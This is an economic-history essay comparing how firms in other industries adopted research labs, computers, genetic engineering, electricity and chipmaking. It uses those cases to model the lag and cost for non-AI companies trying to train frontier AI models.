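A company with its own laboratory counts as having reached reproduction. Parity would mean working close to the best research of the day, and far fewer companies did. In Arora and colleagues' sample, 196 firms (42%) published at least one scientific paper between 1926 and 1940, but publication is an unreliable sign of parity. Some papers didn't report leading research, such as one from Western Union describing a transatlantic cable it had laid. Du Pont published only 21 papers, even though it had more than 3,000 laboratory staff and invented nylon. The evidence is clearer at the very top, where the industrial scientists who won Nobel prizes in the 1930s, Irving Langmuir and Clinton Davisson, worked for General Electric and AT&T, two of the original pioneers.

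In *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues sorted firms active between 1945 and 1980 into leaders, absorbers and followers. They found that only a small fraction of the firms did research at the scientific frontier. Absorbers did research mainly so that they could use outside discoveries, an ability economists call absorptive capacity.

Worley's lists also show how hard it was to stay among the largest research employers. Of the top 100 in 1927, 44 had dropped out by 1938 because their staffs grew too slowly, not because they had merged with another company on the list. These were mostly the smaller ones, and together they employed 13% of the group's research staff. The 100 companies of 1938 employed nearly three times as many researchers as the 100 of 1927, so a firm that kept its laboratory open without expanding it fell behind. As Worley warns,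 the size of a research staff does not measure its results, but it gives a rough idea of what keeping up involved.

### Computers and the programs that ran on them

J. Lyons & Co. ran tea shops and restaurants in Britain and sold baked goods, which produced a great deal of clerical work. In 1947 two of its managers, Oliver Standingford and Raymond Thompson, visited the United States to find out whether computers could help. According to ITPro's *First business computer LEO celebrates 60th birthday*, they told the board that spending £100,000 on a computer would save £50,000 a year.

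On the same trip they learned that Cambridge University was building a computer, EDSAC. Lyons put £3,000 into the project, according to Archives of IT, a British oral-history and research site, and EDSAC ran its first program in 1949. Cambridge then let Lyons copy the machine, according to Times Higher Education's *Rise and fall of pioneer who made payroll a piece of cake*. Lyons hired an engineer, John Pinkerton, and adapted the design for office work as LEO, the Lyons Electronic Office.

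Our Computer Heritage, a project on early British computers, reports that LEO was running simple programs by February 1951 and was fully operational for business work by the end of 1953. ITPro dates its first office job to 17 November 1951. Accounts disagree about whether that job was payroll or valuing bakery goods, but 1951 is a safe date for when a caterer had its own working computer.

Lyons was therefore about two years behind Cambridge. As a calculating machine, LEO was a reproduction of the one Cambridge had already built, made with the help of its designers. But no earlier computer had done office work, so Lyons was the leader on that narrower measure.

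Other companies, including Ford and the steelmaker Stewarts & Lloyds, asked Lyons to build computers for them too. In November 1954 Lyons founded a subsidiary, LEO Computers, which sold 11 machines of its second model and 94 of its third. Lyons ran into financial difficulties in the 1960s. It merged the subsidiary with English Electric's computer division in 1963 and sold its remaining stake in 1964, according to the Science Museum Group's *LEO Computers Limited*. The business became part of the British computer maker ICL in 1968. Lyons, a caterer, had made computers for about 13 years, and hardly any company from a comparable industry followed it.

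Bank of America and American Airlines also wanted computers, but they turned to suppliers to build them. The bank hired the Stanford Research Institute to design ERMA, a system that processed cheques by reading account numbers printed in magnetic ink. General Electric built the production machines, which entered service in 1959. IBM worked with American Airlines on SABRE, which kept seat reservations for the whole airline in one central record and was fully running by 1964. Both customers knew things the suppliers didn't, such as how a branch handles a damaged cheque or what a booking agent needs to see. They shaped systems that were among the most advanced of their day, but neither company learned to manufacture computers.

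Programming spread much further. Companies that bought or rented a computer in the 1950s needed programs for payroll, stock and billing, but could buy little ready-made software. Lyons wrote its own from the beginning. In 1955 users of a large IBM computer, including several aircraft makers around Los Angeles, formed a group called SHARE to exchange the programs they had written. New languages, notably FORTRAN in 1957 and COBOL a few years later, then let programmers work without learning most of the machine's internal codes, and employers could train people who had never seen a computer.

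The date of about 1970 for when most large companies had programmers is a judgement, because no survey as systematic as the National Research Council's establishes it. A date five years earlier or later would be just as defensible. Many of these companies were at parity in software tailored to their own business, since nobody else was writing a better payroll program for them. They left operating systems and hardware to the computer manufacturers. An insurer that adapts an open-weight model to its claims files today is in much the same position as one that wrote claims programs on an IBM machine in 1965.

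### Genetic engineering in established drug companies

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. Scientists can, for example, insert a human gene into a bacterium, which then makes the human protein. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated the technique in 1973, and Boyer co-founded the start-up Genentech in 1976 to make medicines with it.

Established drug companies already made medicines but were new to genetic engineering. Their researchers found medicines largely by testing great numbers of chemical compounds. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), citing work by Rebecca Henderson and Iain Cockburn, explain in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* that the companies wanted genetic engineering because it seemed to offer a way around this testing. A shortage of molecular and cell biologists in industry held them back. Many people with these skills were professors, and some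 of them founded their own companies.

Adams and colleagues' own data make it unlikely that drug companies waited a decade because they hadn't read the scientific papers. They found that companies cited university research most often about three years after it appeared, and that drugs and biotechnology were among the fastest industries. The citations cover all of science from 1981 to 1999, so they miss the very first years of genetic engineering.

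For a time, the industry divided the work. In their 2004 draft, Adams and colleagues describe a two-tier structure in which newer firms had the science and older ones had the testing facilities, marketing and distribution. Human insulin, which reached the market in 1982, fits this description. Genentech engineered the bacteria, and Eli Lilly, which had sold insulin for decades, produced and marketed the drug. Lilly is the natural choice for the first able outsider, but this is a judgement, because Lilly had not done the original genetic work.

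In *Present at the Revolution*, Zucker and Darby (1995) followed one large American drug company through the shift to biotechnology. It moved somewhat later than the specialised biotechnology firms, then spent heavily on recruiting scientists once its managers had decided to act. One company can't show what was typical, but Zucker and Darby report the same sequence for the established companies as a group, which were slow at first and then greatly increased their share of patents and of commercial ties to "star" scientists during the 1980s. Their existing know-how, such as how to get a drug to patients, kept its value, so the new technology did not make them obsolete.

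Darby and Zucker (2001) found in *Change or die* that the location of star academic scientists who were actively publishing largely determined where and when American firms adopted biotechnology. The effect in Japan was similar but much weaker. Unlike their American colleagues, professors at Japan's national universities faced restrictions on founding companies or owning shares in them.

Established companies varied in whether they reached parity. *Responding to a potentially disruptive technology* (Birkinshaw, Visnjic and Best, 2018) traced 12 large drug firms over 25 years. All recognised biotechnology's potential, but some moved early and others late. The early movers kept their lead in sales of biotechnology-based drugs, while most late movers made large acquisitions to catch up. As with SpaceX and xAI, those acquisitions don't count as learning to build the technology.

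Many established drug companies invested in research on two later technologies, monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made versions of the immune system's antibodies) and gene therapy, and still failed to adapt. Kapoor and Klueter (2015) studied these efforts using data on 50 companies from 1989 to 2008, according to IESE Business School. They argue that the outcome depended partly on who did the research and who then decided whether to develop it, because some arrangements better protected new work from the organisation's existing habits. A bank with an excellent AI team could have the same problem if the managers who approve its projects judge them like any other software purchase.

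### What made learning possible

In all three histories a newcomer could start small. The ten companies at the bottom of Worley's 1927 list had 171 research staff in total, so about 17 people were enough to put a company among the 100 largest research employers in the country. General Electric's laboratory had 8 employees in 1901 and 102 five years later, according to the INCOIS notes. The leaders spent much more (AT&T's research budget was $11.7 million in 1925 and Du Pont's was $2 million), but a rubber company could benefit from its own laboratory without matching either of them.

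The same was true of programming, where a small staff could automate one office task and then the next. Starting to make computers was also cheap for Lyons, which had a university's design to copy, but a manufacturer then had to develop a new model every few years and find enough customers to pay for it. Small-scale model training is also cheap, but it doesn't bring the reward the rubber company got, because a retailer that trains a modest model could usually have rented or downloaded a better one.

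Newcomers could also find or train the people they needed. According to Pithan, American universities in the late nineteenth century produced more scientists than they could employ, and many had done graduate work in Germany, where some had seen industrial research. MacGarvie and Furman found that university research also caused the laboratories of American drug companies to grow between 1927 and 1946. Programming required even less preparation. The exception was genetic engineering, where skilled people were scarce. Start-ups entered that field first, and established companies had to recruit or buy the expertise.

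Finally, the technology was close to something the company already knew well. Kodak's chemists worked on film, an oil company's on refining, and a drug company's biologists on drugs. Companies could also hire outside laboratories. The Mellon Institute, founded in 1913 to do contract research, increased its contract revenue from $300,000 in 1919 to $800,000 in 1929. But Arora and colleagues explain that contract research worked best for general, well-specified problems, because a client with a problem specific to its own plant first had to teach the outsiders about the plant. Most companies with a research programme therefore had good reason to do much of the research themselves.

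Lyons only partly meets this condition. Its managers understood clerical work better than any computer maker did, which helped them design and program LEO. That knowledge helped less in manufacturing computers for steelworks and car plants. A bank building a general-purpose AI model would face a similar problem, because its knowledge of lending bears on only a small part of what the model has to do.

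Three successful cases can't prove that any of these conditions is necessary, and the conditions overlap. But the outsiders made less progress where one of the conditions weakened. Drug companies waited for biologists, for example, and Lyons stopped making computers.

### Dates and lags

In the table, an asterisk marks a judgement. Research laboratories are dated from 1900, when General Electric opened the first of the pioneering American ones. Starting from the German laboratories of 1882 would add 18 years to both lags. Genetic engineering is dated from the founding of Genentech in 1976, and starting from the 1973 experiment would add three years. The date when the ability to do genetic engineering became common, about 1990, is based on established companies' gains during the 1980s. It would be later if it had to include the firms that caught up by acquisition.

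| Ability | Leaders | First able outsider | Common among large firms | Lag to first outsider | Lag until common | Level outsiders reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a research laboratory | 1900, General Electric | 1912, Kodak* | About 1940* | 12 years | About 40 years | Mostly reproduction, parity at a few |
| Building computers | 1949, Cambridge | 1951, Lyons | Never | 2 years | None | Close to parity*, given up by 1964 |
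| Programming | 1949, Cambridge | 1951, Lyons | About 1970* | 2 years | About 20 years | Parity in programs for their own use* |
| Genetic engineering of drugs | 1976, Genentech* | 1982, Eli Lilly* | About 1990, within the drug industry* | 6 years | About 14 years | Parity at some early movers*, purchase by many late ones |

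## Cases in which other industries stopped building and bought instead

Industries that learn to make a technology themselves may later stop and buy it instead. Around 1900, most of the electric motors in American factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves, but factories now buy most of their electricity. Around 1950, a telephone company and a carmaker began making chips for their own products, and both have since given up their chip plants. Use of both electricity and chips has still grown greatly.

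### Factories that generated their own electricity

Before electricity, factories drove their machines from a central steam engine or water wheel through long shafts and leather belts. Manufacturers who wanted electric motors in the 1890s often had to generate their own current because utilities did not yet reach most factories. Devine explains in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* that many did so because they could then switch off the motor of an idle department, whereas a main shaft had to turn while any machine was running, and because they could place machines in whatever order suited the work. The better layout mattered more than the coal saved, since fuel for generating electricity made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs.

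*Power in manufacturing*, by Atack and Bateman, gives the census figures used to calculate the shares below. These figures measure machine capacity in horsepower, not the electricity used.

| Year | Share of electric-motor capacity running on the factory's own electricity | Capacity of those motors (million horsepower) | Own engines and water wheels as a share of all factory power capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
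| 1899 | 63% | 0.3 | 98% |
| 1904 | 72% | 1.1 | 97% |
| 1909 | 64% | 2.9 | 91% |
| 1914 | 56% | 4.7 | 83% |
| 1919 | 43% | 6.6 | 68% |
| 1929 | 36% | 12.1 | 47% |
| 1939 | 36% | 16.0 | 42% |
| 1954 | 21% | 19.2 | 33% |
| 1962 | 17% | 21.1 | 30% |

The self-generated share fell from 72% to 43% in 15 years, but at the 1904 peak electric motors made up only 12% of factory power. The last column also counts engines that drove machines directly, so it covers all the power factories generated for themselves. It probably exaggerates the decline, because giving every machine its own motor took several times as much motor capacity as driving machines in groups, as Devine points out, and these motors rarely all ran at full load together.

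Surprisingly, the third column never falls. According to Rough Type's *Power shift*, a blog post that treats this history as a preview of business computing, companies had shut down most of their private generators by 1930. That is hard to reconcile with Devine's figures, which show generating capacity in factories rising from 4,538 megawatts in 1920 to 7,467 in 1929 and 15,590 in 1954. Many small generators may have closed while large plants expanded, but manufacturers as a group kept the ability to generate their own power. They also kept up technically, since by 1939 steam turbines supplied 69% of the power for factory generators, about the same proportion as at the utilities. But their ability was fairly modest, because most factories ran equipment that electrical manufacturers had built.

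The utilities grew much faster, from 1,211 megawatts in 1902 to 29,828 in 1929. Alternating current, which spread after 1895, allowed one power station to serve distant customers. The steam turbine then made large stations cheap. It cost less than a steam engine of the same power, and its cost per unit of power fell faster with size, an advantage that a single factory could not match. A large station needed many customers. Samuel Insull, who ran Commonwealth Edison in Chicago, got them by merging small utilities and their markets. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free.

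Factories that already had generators were slow to switch, because few owners would write off equipment they had paid for. Much of the fall in the self-generated share came from new factories and from small firms that could never have afforded a generator, both of which bought power from the start. *Gains from factory electrification*, which covers manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, supports this account, as factories near hydropower plants were more likely to electrify. For large users, the choice between generating and buying still depended on the plant, and Knowledge Problem's *the central station and the isolated plant* argues that they should reconsider it whenever technology or energy prices change.

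### Chips made for a company's own products

Captive producers make a component for their own use, while merchant producers sell theirs on the open market. In chips, captive production began with AT&T, whose Bell Laboratories invented the transistor, the electronic switch from which chips are built, in 1947. The company then shared its know-how unusually freely, licensing its patents widely, publishing the methods and inviting interested firms to visit. Langlois and Steinmueller's *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* describes this as a bet that other firms' improvements would be worth more to the telephone business than a monopoly on an immature device. Many companies took up the offer. By 1959 new firms had 63% of American semiconductor sales, ahead of AT&T's manufacturing arm and the established makers of vacuum tubes, the components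 that transistors replaced.

Licences allowed companies that used transistors to make their own, and a few were big enough to find it worthwhile. Of the roughly $252 million worth of transistors sold in the United States in 1963, computers accounted for $41.6 million and car radios for $20.6 million. General Motors' Delco division, which made radios for its cars, had started producing transistors in the mid-1950s. The National Research Council's *Semiconductors* (1992) lists IBM, AT&T and General Motors as the main captive makers, meaning companies that made semiconductors for their own use. IBM built computers and AT&T had invented the transistor, so only General Motors clearly came from another industry, which makes this period weak evidence of what companies in other industries can do.

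Keeping a chip plant up to date was also harder than starting one. Around 1960, Fairchild's planar process, which produced transistors in large batches, made obsolete most of the production lines that the American military had helped to pay for. A company that made chips for its own use had to keep rebuilding its plant as processes changed, and by 1992 a new plant cost about $500 million for microprocessors and about $350 million for memory chips. By then AT&T was selling half of its output to other companies. The National Research Council reported a projection that by 1995 IBM would be the largest producer of chips for outside sale. This suggests that even firms this large could no longer fill a modern plant with their own orders.

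AT&T, General Motors and IBM all stopped making their own chips. AT&T spun off its equipment business, including chips, as Lucent in 1996. General Motors, which had made chips for more than 40 years, spun off Delphi, the parts maker that by then owned Delco, in 1999. IBM handed its plants to the contract manufacturer GlobalFoundries in 2015. *From Fabless to Fabs Everywhere*, by Yeung, Huang and Xing, includes Intel, with $30.2 billion in sales, among the leading chip firms of 2000, but not IBM. In all three cases, plants kept running under new owners.

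### How chip manufacture became something to buy

In the 1970s a company that wanted a custom chip needed its own plant, or a chip maker willing to both design and manufacture it. Kuan and West (2020), in *Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence*, explain that each manufacturer kept its design rules secret and that its design files worked only with its own production process. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox set out to separate design from manufacturing. They wrote simplified rules that set the sizes of a circuit's parts relative to each other, not in fixed measurements, so a design remained usable as manufacturers shrank their circuits. Mead's colleagues added an open file format. In 1979 Conway organised a trial that sent 124 designs from 11 universities to a plant, and the finished chips were on their way back 29 days later.

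From 1981 MOSIS, a service funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, routinely had outside chip designs made by finding spare capacity at existing manufacturers. This was good enough for research but a poor basis for a business. Chip makers took outside work to fill idle machines, so the capacity vanished whenever their own products sold well, and they often claimed rights to the designs they manufactured. Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, founded TSMC in Taiwan in 1987 to remove both problems. It was a foundry that made only other companies' chips, so it had no products of its own to prioritise. Its backers included the Taiwanese government and the Dutch company Philips.

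For years the foundry sold older technology. Paolo Gargini, formerly of Intel, told Communications of the ACM that TSMC came within range of the leading companies only around 2000. Until then, a user who needed the best chips and could not buy them from a merchant chipmaker still had a reason to own a plant. Even so, about 250 fabless firms, which design chips but own no plants, started in Silicon Valley between 1985 and 1994. According to Yeung and colleagues, fabless firms' share of world chip sales rose from 7.6% in 2000 to about a third in 2020, while the foundry market grew more than sixfold.

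### Plants that only three companies still build

Yeung and colleagues report that a leading-edge chip plant cost about $200 million in 1983, $400 million in 1990 and $3 billion in 2001. By the early 2020s it cost well over $20 billion, a hundredfold increase in about 40 years, or a doubling every six years. World chip sales only doubled between 2000 and 2020, from $221 billion to $466 billion, so the cost of one plant rose from a little over 1% of the industry's annual sales to more than 4%.

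Chip firms name each generation of manufacturing technology in nanometres (nm), and newer generations have smaller numbers. The names are partly marketing. Wong and Plummer note in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* that Intel's 10 nm is roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7 nm. This makes it hard to count firms by generation, and the two oldest counts in the table are minimums. All the counts are for logic chips, which do the calculating in a computer or phone, and exclude memory chips.

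| Generation | Companies that developed it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm, from about 2007 | AMD, IBM, Intel, Samsung, Texas Instruments, TSMC, UMC and others | At least 7 |
| 14 nm, from about 2014 | GlobalFoundries, Intel, Samsung, SMIC, TSMC, UMC | At least 6 |
| 7 nm, from 2018 | Intel, Samsung, TSMC, and later SMIC on a smaller scale | 3, or 4 with SMIC |
| 5 and 3 nm, as of early 2023 | Samsung, TSMC | 2 |
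| 2 nm, as of early 2026 | Intel, Samsung, TSMC | 3 |

Texas Instruments announced in 2007 that it would develop no manufacturing process after its 45 nm generation and would rely on foundries (contract chipmakers) instead. AMD gave up its chip plants, or fabs, in 2009, although its co-founder Jerry Sanders had declared in 1991 that "real men have fabs." GlobalFoundries, which took over the plants of both AMD and IBM, stopped developing its 7 nm process in August 2018. Intel kept developing new processes, but it went from three years ahead of its rivals to three years behind in about six years, according to Wong and Plummer, and in 2023 it was paying TSMC to make its most advanced chips.

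Gargini estimated that a company needs annual revenue of about $30 billion to stay at the leading edge of chipmaking. Intel, Samsung and TSMC were the only chipmakers with that much revenue in 2020, according to Yeung and colleagues' figures. This match is limited evidence for the estimate, because Gargini made it when only those three companies remained at the leading edge.

Most of the companies that dropped out did not stop making chips. Texas Instruments still runs plants with older technology, which suits products such as car electronics that stay on sale for many years. In 2019, less than 5% of the world's chip-making capacity was for generations below 10 nm. So the ability to make older generations remained fairly common among chip makers, while the number of firms able to make the newest fell to three, all from the electronics industry.

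### Rising cost and a reliable market

Companies stopped making products for their own use because plants became too expensive for any one company's needs to justify, and because they could now reliably buy the products on the market. These two causes are easy to confuse because they arose at the same time in the chip industry.

In the first case, Apple could pay for a $20 billion plant but would have difficulty keeping it busy. Over ten years, the plant would cost $2 billion a year before wages, materials or repairs. If four companies shared it equally, each would pay $500 million a year. A company that built alone but needed only a quarter of the output would pay the full $2 billion for the same number of chips. A foundry avoids this by pooling orders from many designers, just as Insull's power stations pooled demand from many factories.

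Electricity is the closest case to a pure market effect. Many factories could still afford generators, as their growing capacity shows, but the share of power they generated fell once utilities offered cheap, convenient power. GlobalFoundries is the closest case to a pure cost effect. It sold to many customers, so finding a better supplier cannot explain why it left the leading edge. In captive production, the two causes seem to have affected different firms at different times. In 1983, a start-up could not afford a $200 million plant, but IBM or General Motors could. Foundries therefore attracted small firms first, and the largest users gave up their plants after the price had passed $500 million and, in IBM's case, many billions.

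If this is right, buyers should consider building again when supply becomes unreliable. Some evidence supports this. Wong and Plummer found that leading foundries favour big customers when capacity is short, which leaves small designers with technology a few generations old. During the pandemic, shortages reached much larger buyers. But the money for new plants came mainly from governments, with $52 billion in subsidies from the United States and a €43 billion programme in the European Union, and much of the investment was to come from existing chip makers. Even when a shortage makes a company want its own plant, keeping that plant fully used is no easier than before.

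Buyers of AI models are in a position more like that of a factory owner in 1919 than a chip user in 1980. Several developers already sell access to models at or near the frontier, whereas TSMC took more than a decade to approach the leading chipmakers. Banks and retailers may therefore never go through a long period of building their own models, because that period depended on the lack of a good supplier.

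### Designing chips without making them

Some large users, such as Apple, Alphabet, Amazon and Tesla, have taken back part of the work. They now design chips for their own products and data centres and leave the manufacturing to others. Designing a 5 nm chip cost more than $540 million in 2020 and took hundreds of engineers several years, according to Yeung and colleagues. That is less than 3% of the price of a plant. Users also have a reason to pay for the design because they know better than any supplier what the chip has to do.

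This movement offers limited evidence about other industries because three of the four companies are technology firms. The exception is Tesla, which introduced its own driver-assistance chip in 2019 and had Samsung manufacture it. Tesla might go further, since Elon Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that it would probably have to build a plant to get enough chips. Until such a plant produces chips, Tesla's return to in-house work is limited to design, the part of the job closest to its product.

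AI developers that train on rented chips already resemble fabless chip firms, because they supply the design and another company owns the expensive plant. But they still have to pay for their own experiments and training runs, whose cost has been rising. They also usually have to run the training themselves, whereas a fabless firm can send its finished design to a foundry to be manufactured.

### Peaks and declines

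An asterisk marks a judgement. The lag for electricity runs from Edison's first central station in New York to the earliest census figures for generators in factories. The first outsiders may predate those figures, so the true lag may be shorter. Nobody counted captive chip makers consistently, so their peak is uncertain. The row for leading-edge plants starts at 45 nm because earlier counts are unreliable, and it includes chip companies as well as users.

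| Ability | Leaders | First able outsider | Lag to first outsider | Peak | Decline | Level outsiders reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating electricity | 1882, Edison* | By 1889, factories* | At most 7 years | 1904, 72% of factories' electric-motor capacity | 43% by 1919, 17% by 1962, though capacity kept growing | Parity in the type of machine, on a smaller scale* |
| Making chips for own use | 1947, Bell Laboratories | Mid-1950s, General Motors* | About 8 years | 1970s or 1980s* | General Motors out in 1999, IBM in 2015 | Reproduction* |
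| Making leading-edge logic chips | At least 7 companies at 45 nm | None from another industry since then* | None | Before 2007* | 3 companies by early 2026 | None |
| Designing advanced chips without making them | 1985, Xilinx | 2019, Tesla* | 34 years | Not yet reached | None so far | Close to parity in chips for own use* |

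## What it costs to follow the frontier

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. At that rate, training would become a hundred times more expensive in a little over five years, an increase that took about 40 years for leading-edge chip plants. Over the same period, it became much cheaper to train a model as good as one that already existed. A bank or carmaker can therefore wait until it can afford to train a model of any given capability, but the frontier will have advanced by then.

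### Two effects of falling cost

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. Money buys computing operations, and operations buy performance. If $i$ is the investment, $f_h$ the number of operations it buys and $f_a$ the performance those operations yield, then performance $p$ is

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Better chips improve $f_h$ and better algorithms improve $f_a$. Together they can cut costs very quickly. In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy. In 2021, it cost $5. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

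Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more firms can afford it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys a better model each year. They illustrate this with a large developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom ever spends more. The developer reaches a new capability first, then the company, and finally the individual, by which time the developer is well ahead again. Falling costs let all three reach the capability sooner, but in the same order.

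The order matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and larger budgets have barely improved them since. A retailer that only wants to sort invoices may soon reach such a ceiling. The order matters more for a bank that trades against other banks, because a slightly better model may earn it most of the profit. The best scores for general-purpose models are still climbing.

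### How far behind a smaller budget leaves a firm

Suppose the cost of reaching any fixed level falls by a factor of $g$ a year, and the leaders multiply their spending by $h$ a year. Suppose also that another firm always spends a fraction $f$ of the leaders' current spending.

If the leaders spend $S$ now, they spent $S/h^L$ when they were $L$ years younger. The level they reached then has since become cheaper by a factor of $g^L$, so it now costs $S/(gh)^L$. The firm, with its budget of $fS$, can just afford that level when

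$$fS = \frac{S}{(gh)^L}$$

Solving for $L$ gives the lag in years:

$$L = \frac{\ln(1/f)}{\ln(gh)}$$

If computing per dollar grows 1.37-fold each year and the computing that algorithms need falls to a third, $g$ is 1.37 × 3, or about 4.1. If leaders' spending also grows 2.4-fold each year, $gh$ is about 9.9. A firm that spends a hundredth of the leaders' budget is then about 2.0 years behind ($4.61/2.29$). Because $gh$ is close to ten, every tenfold cut in the budget adds about a year, so a firm on a tenth of the leaders' budget would be right at the 12-month limit for parity.

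That firm has to raise its spending 2.4-fold every year as well. If it keeps its budget fixed, its fraction $f$ shrinks by a factor of $h$ each year, and the lag grows each year by

$$\frac{\ln h}{\ln(gh)} \approx 0.38 \text{ years}$$

If a firm's budget stays fixed, its models still improve, but each year they gain only about 0.62 years' worth of the leaders' progress. Even a firm that matched the leaders' budget once and then froze its own would lose parity after 2.6 years.

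The table repeats the calculation with other growth rates, always with hardware at 1.37.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth of leaders' spending | Lag at 1/100 of their budget | Lag added each year by a fixed budget | Share of their budget needed for a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.4× | 2.0 years | 0.38 years | 10% |
| 3× | 3× | 1.8 years | 0.44 years | 8% |
| 3× | 4× | 1.6 years | 0.50 years | 6% |
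| 6× | 2.4× | 1.5 years | 0.29 years | 5% |
| 16× | 2.4× | 1.2 years | 0.22 years | 2% |
| 60× | 2.4× | 0.9 years | 0.17 years | 0.5% |
| 60× | 4× | 0.8 years | 0.24 years | 0.3% |
| 3× | No growth | 3.3 years | None | 24% |

When the leaders' spending grows faster, a firm on a hundredth of their budget has a shorter lag, because the leaders' budgets were far smaller a year or two ago, which puts their older models within the firm's budget. But to stay at a hundredth, the firm has to triple or quadruple its own budget every year. If it can't, faster growth at the top hurts it, as the fourth column shows.

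### How fast costs and efficiency are changing

Hardware is the least disputed input. Cottier and colleagues used an improvement in performance per dollar of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 1.38. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the gain since 2023 at a factor of 1.49 a year. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Using the newer figure in the first row of the table would shorten the lag by less than a month.

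Leaders' spending is probably growing faster than it was. Cottier and colleagues' estimate of 2.4-fold growth a year has a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9 and is based on 41 models released before 2024. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and training compute fivefold. The two figures are consistent, because 3.5 times as much money at 1.49 times the performance per dollar buys about 5.2 times as much computing.

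Company accounts suggest similar growth. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*, citing CNBC, reports that the company's compute and infrastructure costs were up 329%, or a little over fourfold, in the first nine months of the year. These totals include the computing that serves customers, so they are only a rough guide to $h$.

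The estimated cost of following the frontier depends most on how fast algorithms improve, which nobody has measured well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that study's central estimate as 2.83, the source of the usual "threefold" figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one capability score and compared it with training compute and release dates. Its central estimate is sixfold a year. For models with the best algorithms of their time, the estimate rises to about ninefold, with a range of three to 40.

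*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives the highest figures. It finds that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the computing needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. The older threefold estimate used data from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training. The MIRI estimate includes post-training and draws its trend line through the most efficient models of each date. One participant in the LessWrong discussion called the result an overestimate of catch-up progress.

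Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better training data. If so, a newcomer would have to obtain or make that data, and reading about better algorithms would help it less.

For a first-time developer in another industry, the low end of the range seems the safer guide. MIRI's trend follows the most efficient developers, and a carmaker training its first model is unlikely to be one of them. A firm training small models may also gain less from new methods than the average rate implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. One was the switch from an older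 network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and quantity of data.

### The programme behind the final run

A single training run is no longer expensive by the standards of a large company. At the rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the 11 million chip-hours of the $10^{25}$ FLOP run described earlier cost $17 million to $34 million, about the price of a corporate jet. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to pass $10^{25}$ FLOP, in 2023.

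The search that precedes a final run costs several times more than the run itself, as Denain and Wu found at three developers.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Research compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | Second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

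If followers can skip part of the search, final runs should take a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, which cost an estimated $5 million to $51 million. Without its family of video models, the company's share drops to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. That figure is probably too low, because it excludes the video models' training runs but still counts the research behind them in the total. The data therefore give a newcomer little reason to expect to save much on the search.

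These ratios compare spending. They would be lower if they compared computing operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, but the firm pays for idle chips too. A newcomer that budgeted only for the final run would be assuming that it already knew which data, model size and training settings to use, and that its first large run would succeed.

Staff are another large cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, counting equity as pay. GPT-3 had 25 listed contributors and GPT-4 had 284. They caution against applying these percentages to later models, and computing budgets have grown much larger since then.

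Owning the hardware raises the cost further. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's final run at $40 million, counting only the value the chips lost while in use. Buying those chips and the equipment around them cost about $800 million. OpenAI could spread that cost over many other jobs. A drug maker that trained one model a year would have to find other work for the cluster or rent instead, just as a company with its own chip plant had to keep it running at full capacity.

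### What large companies could pay

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, or about $12 billion a year. If the proportion stayed the same in the third quarter, the annual rate had reached about $26 billion, although some of the increase surely went to serving customers. A fair guess for a leader's research computing in late 2026 is therefore about $20 billion a year.

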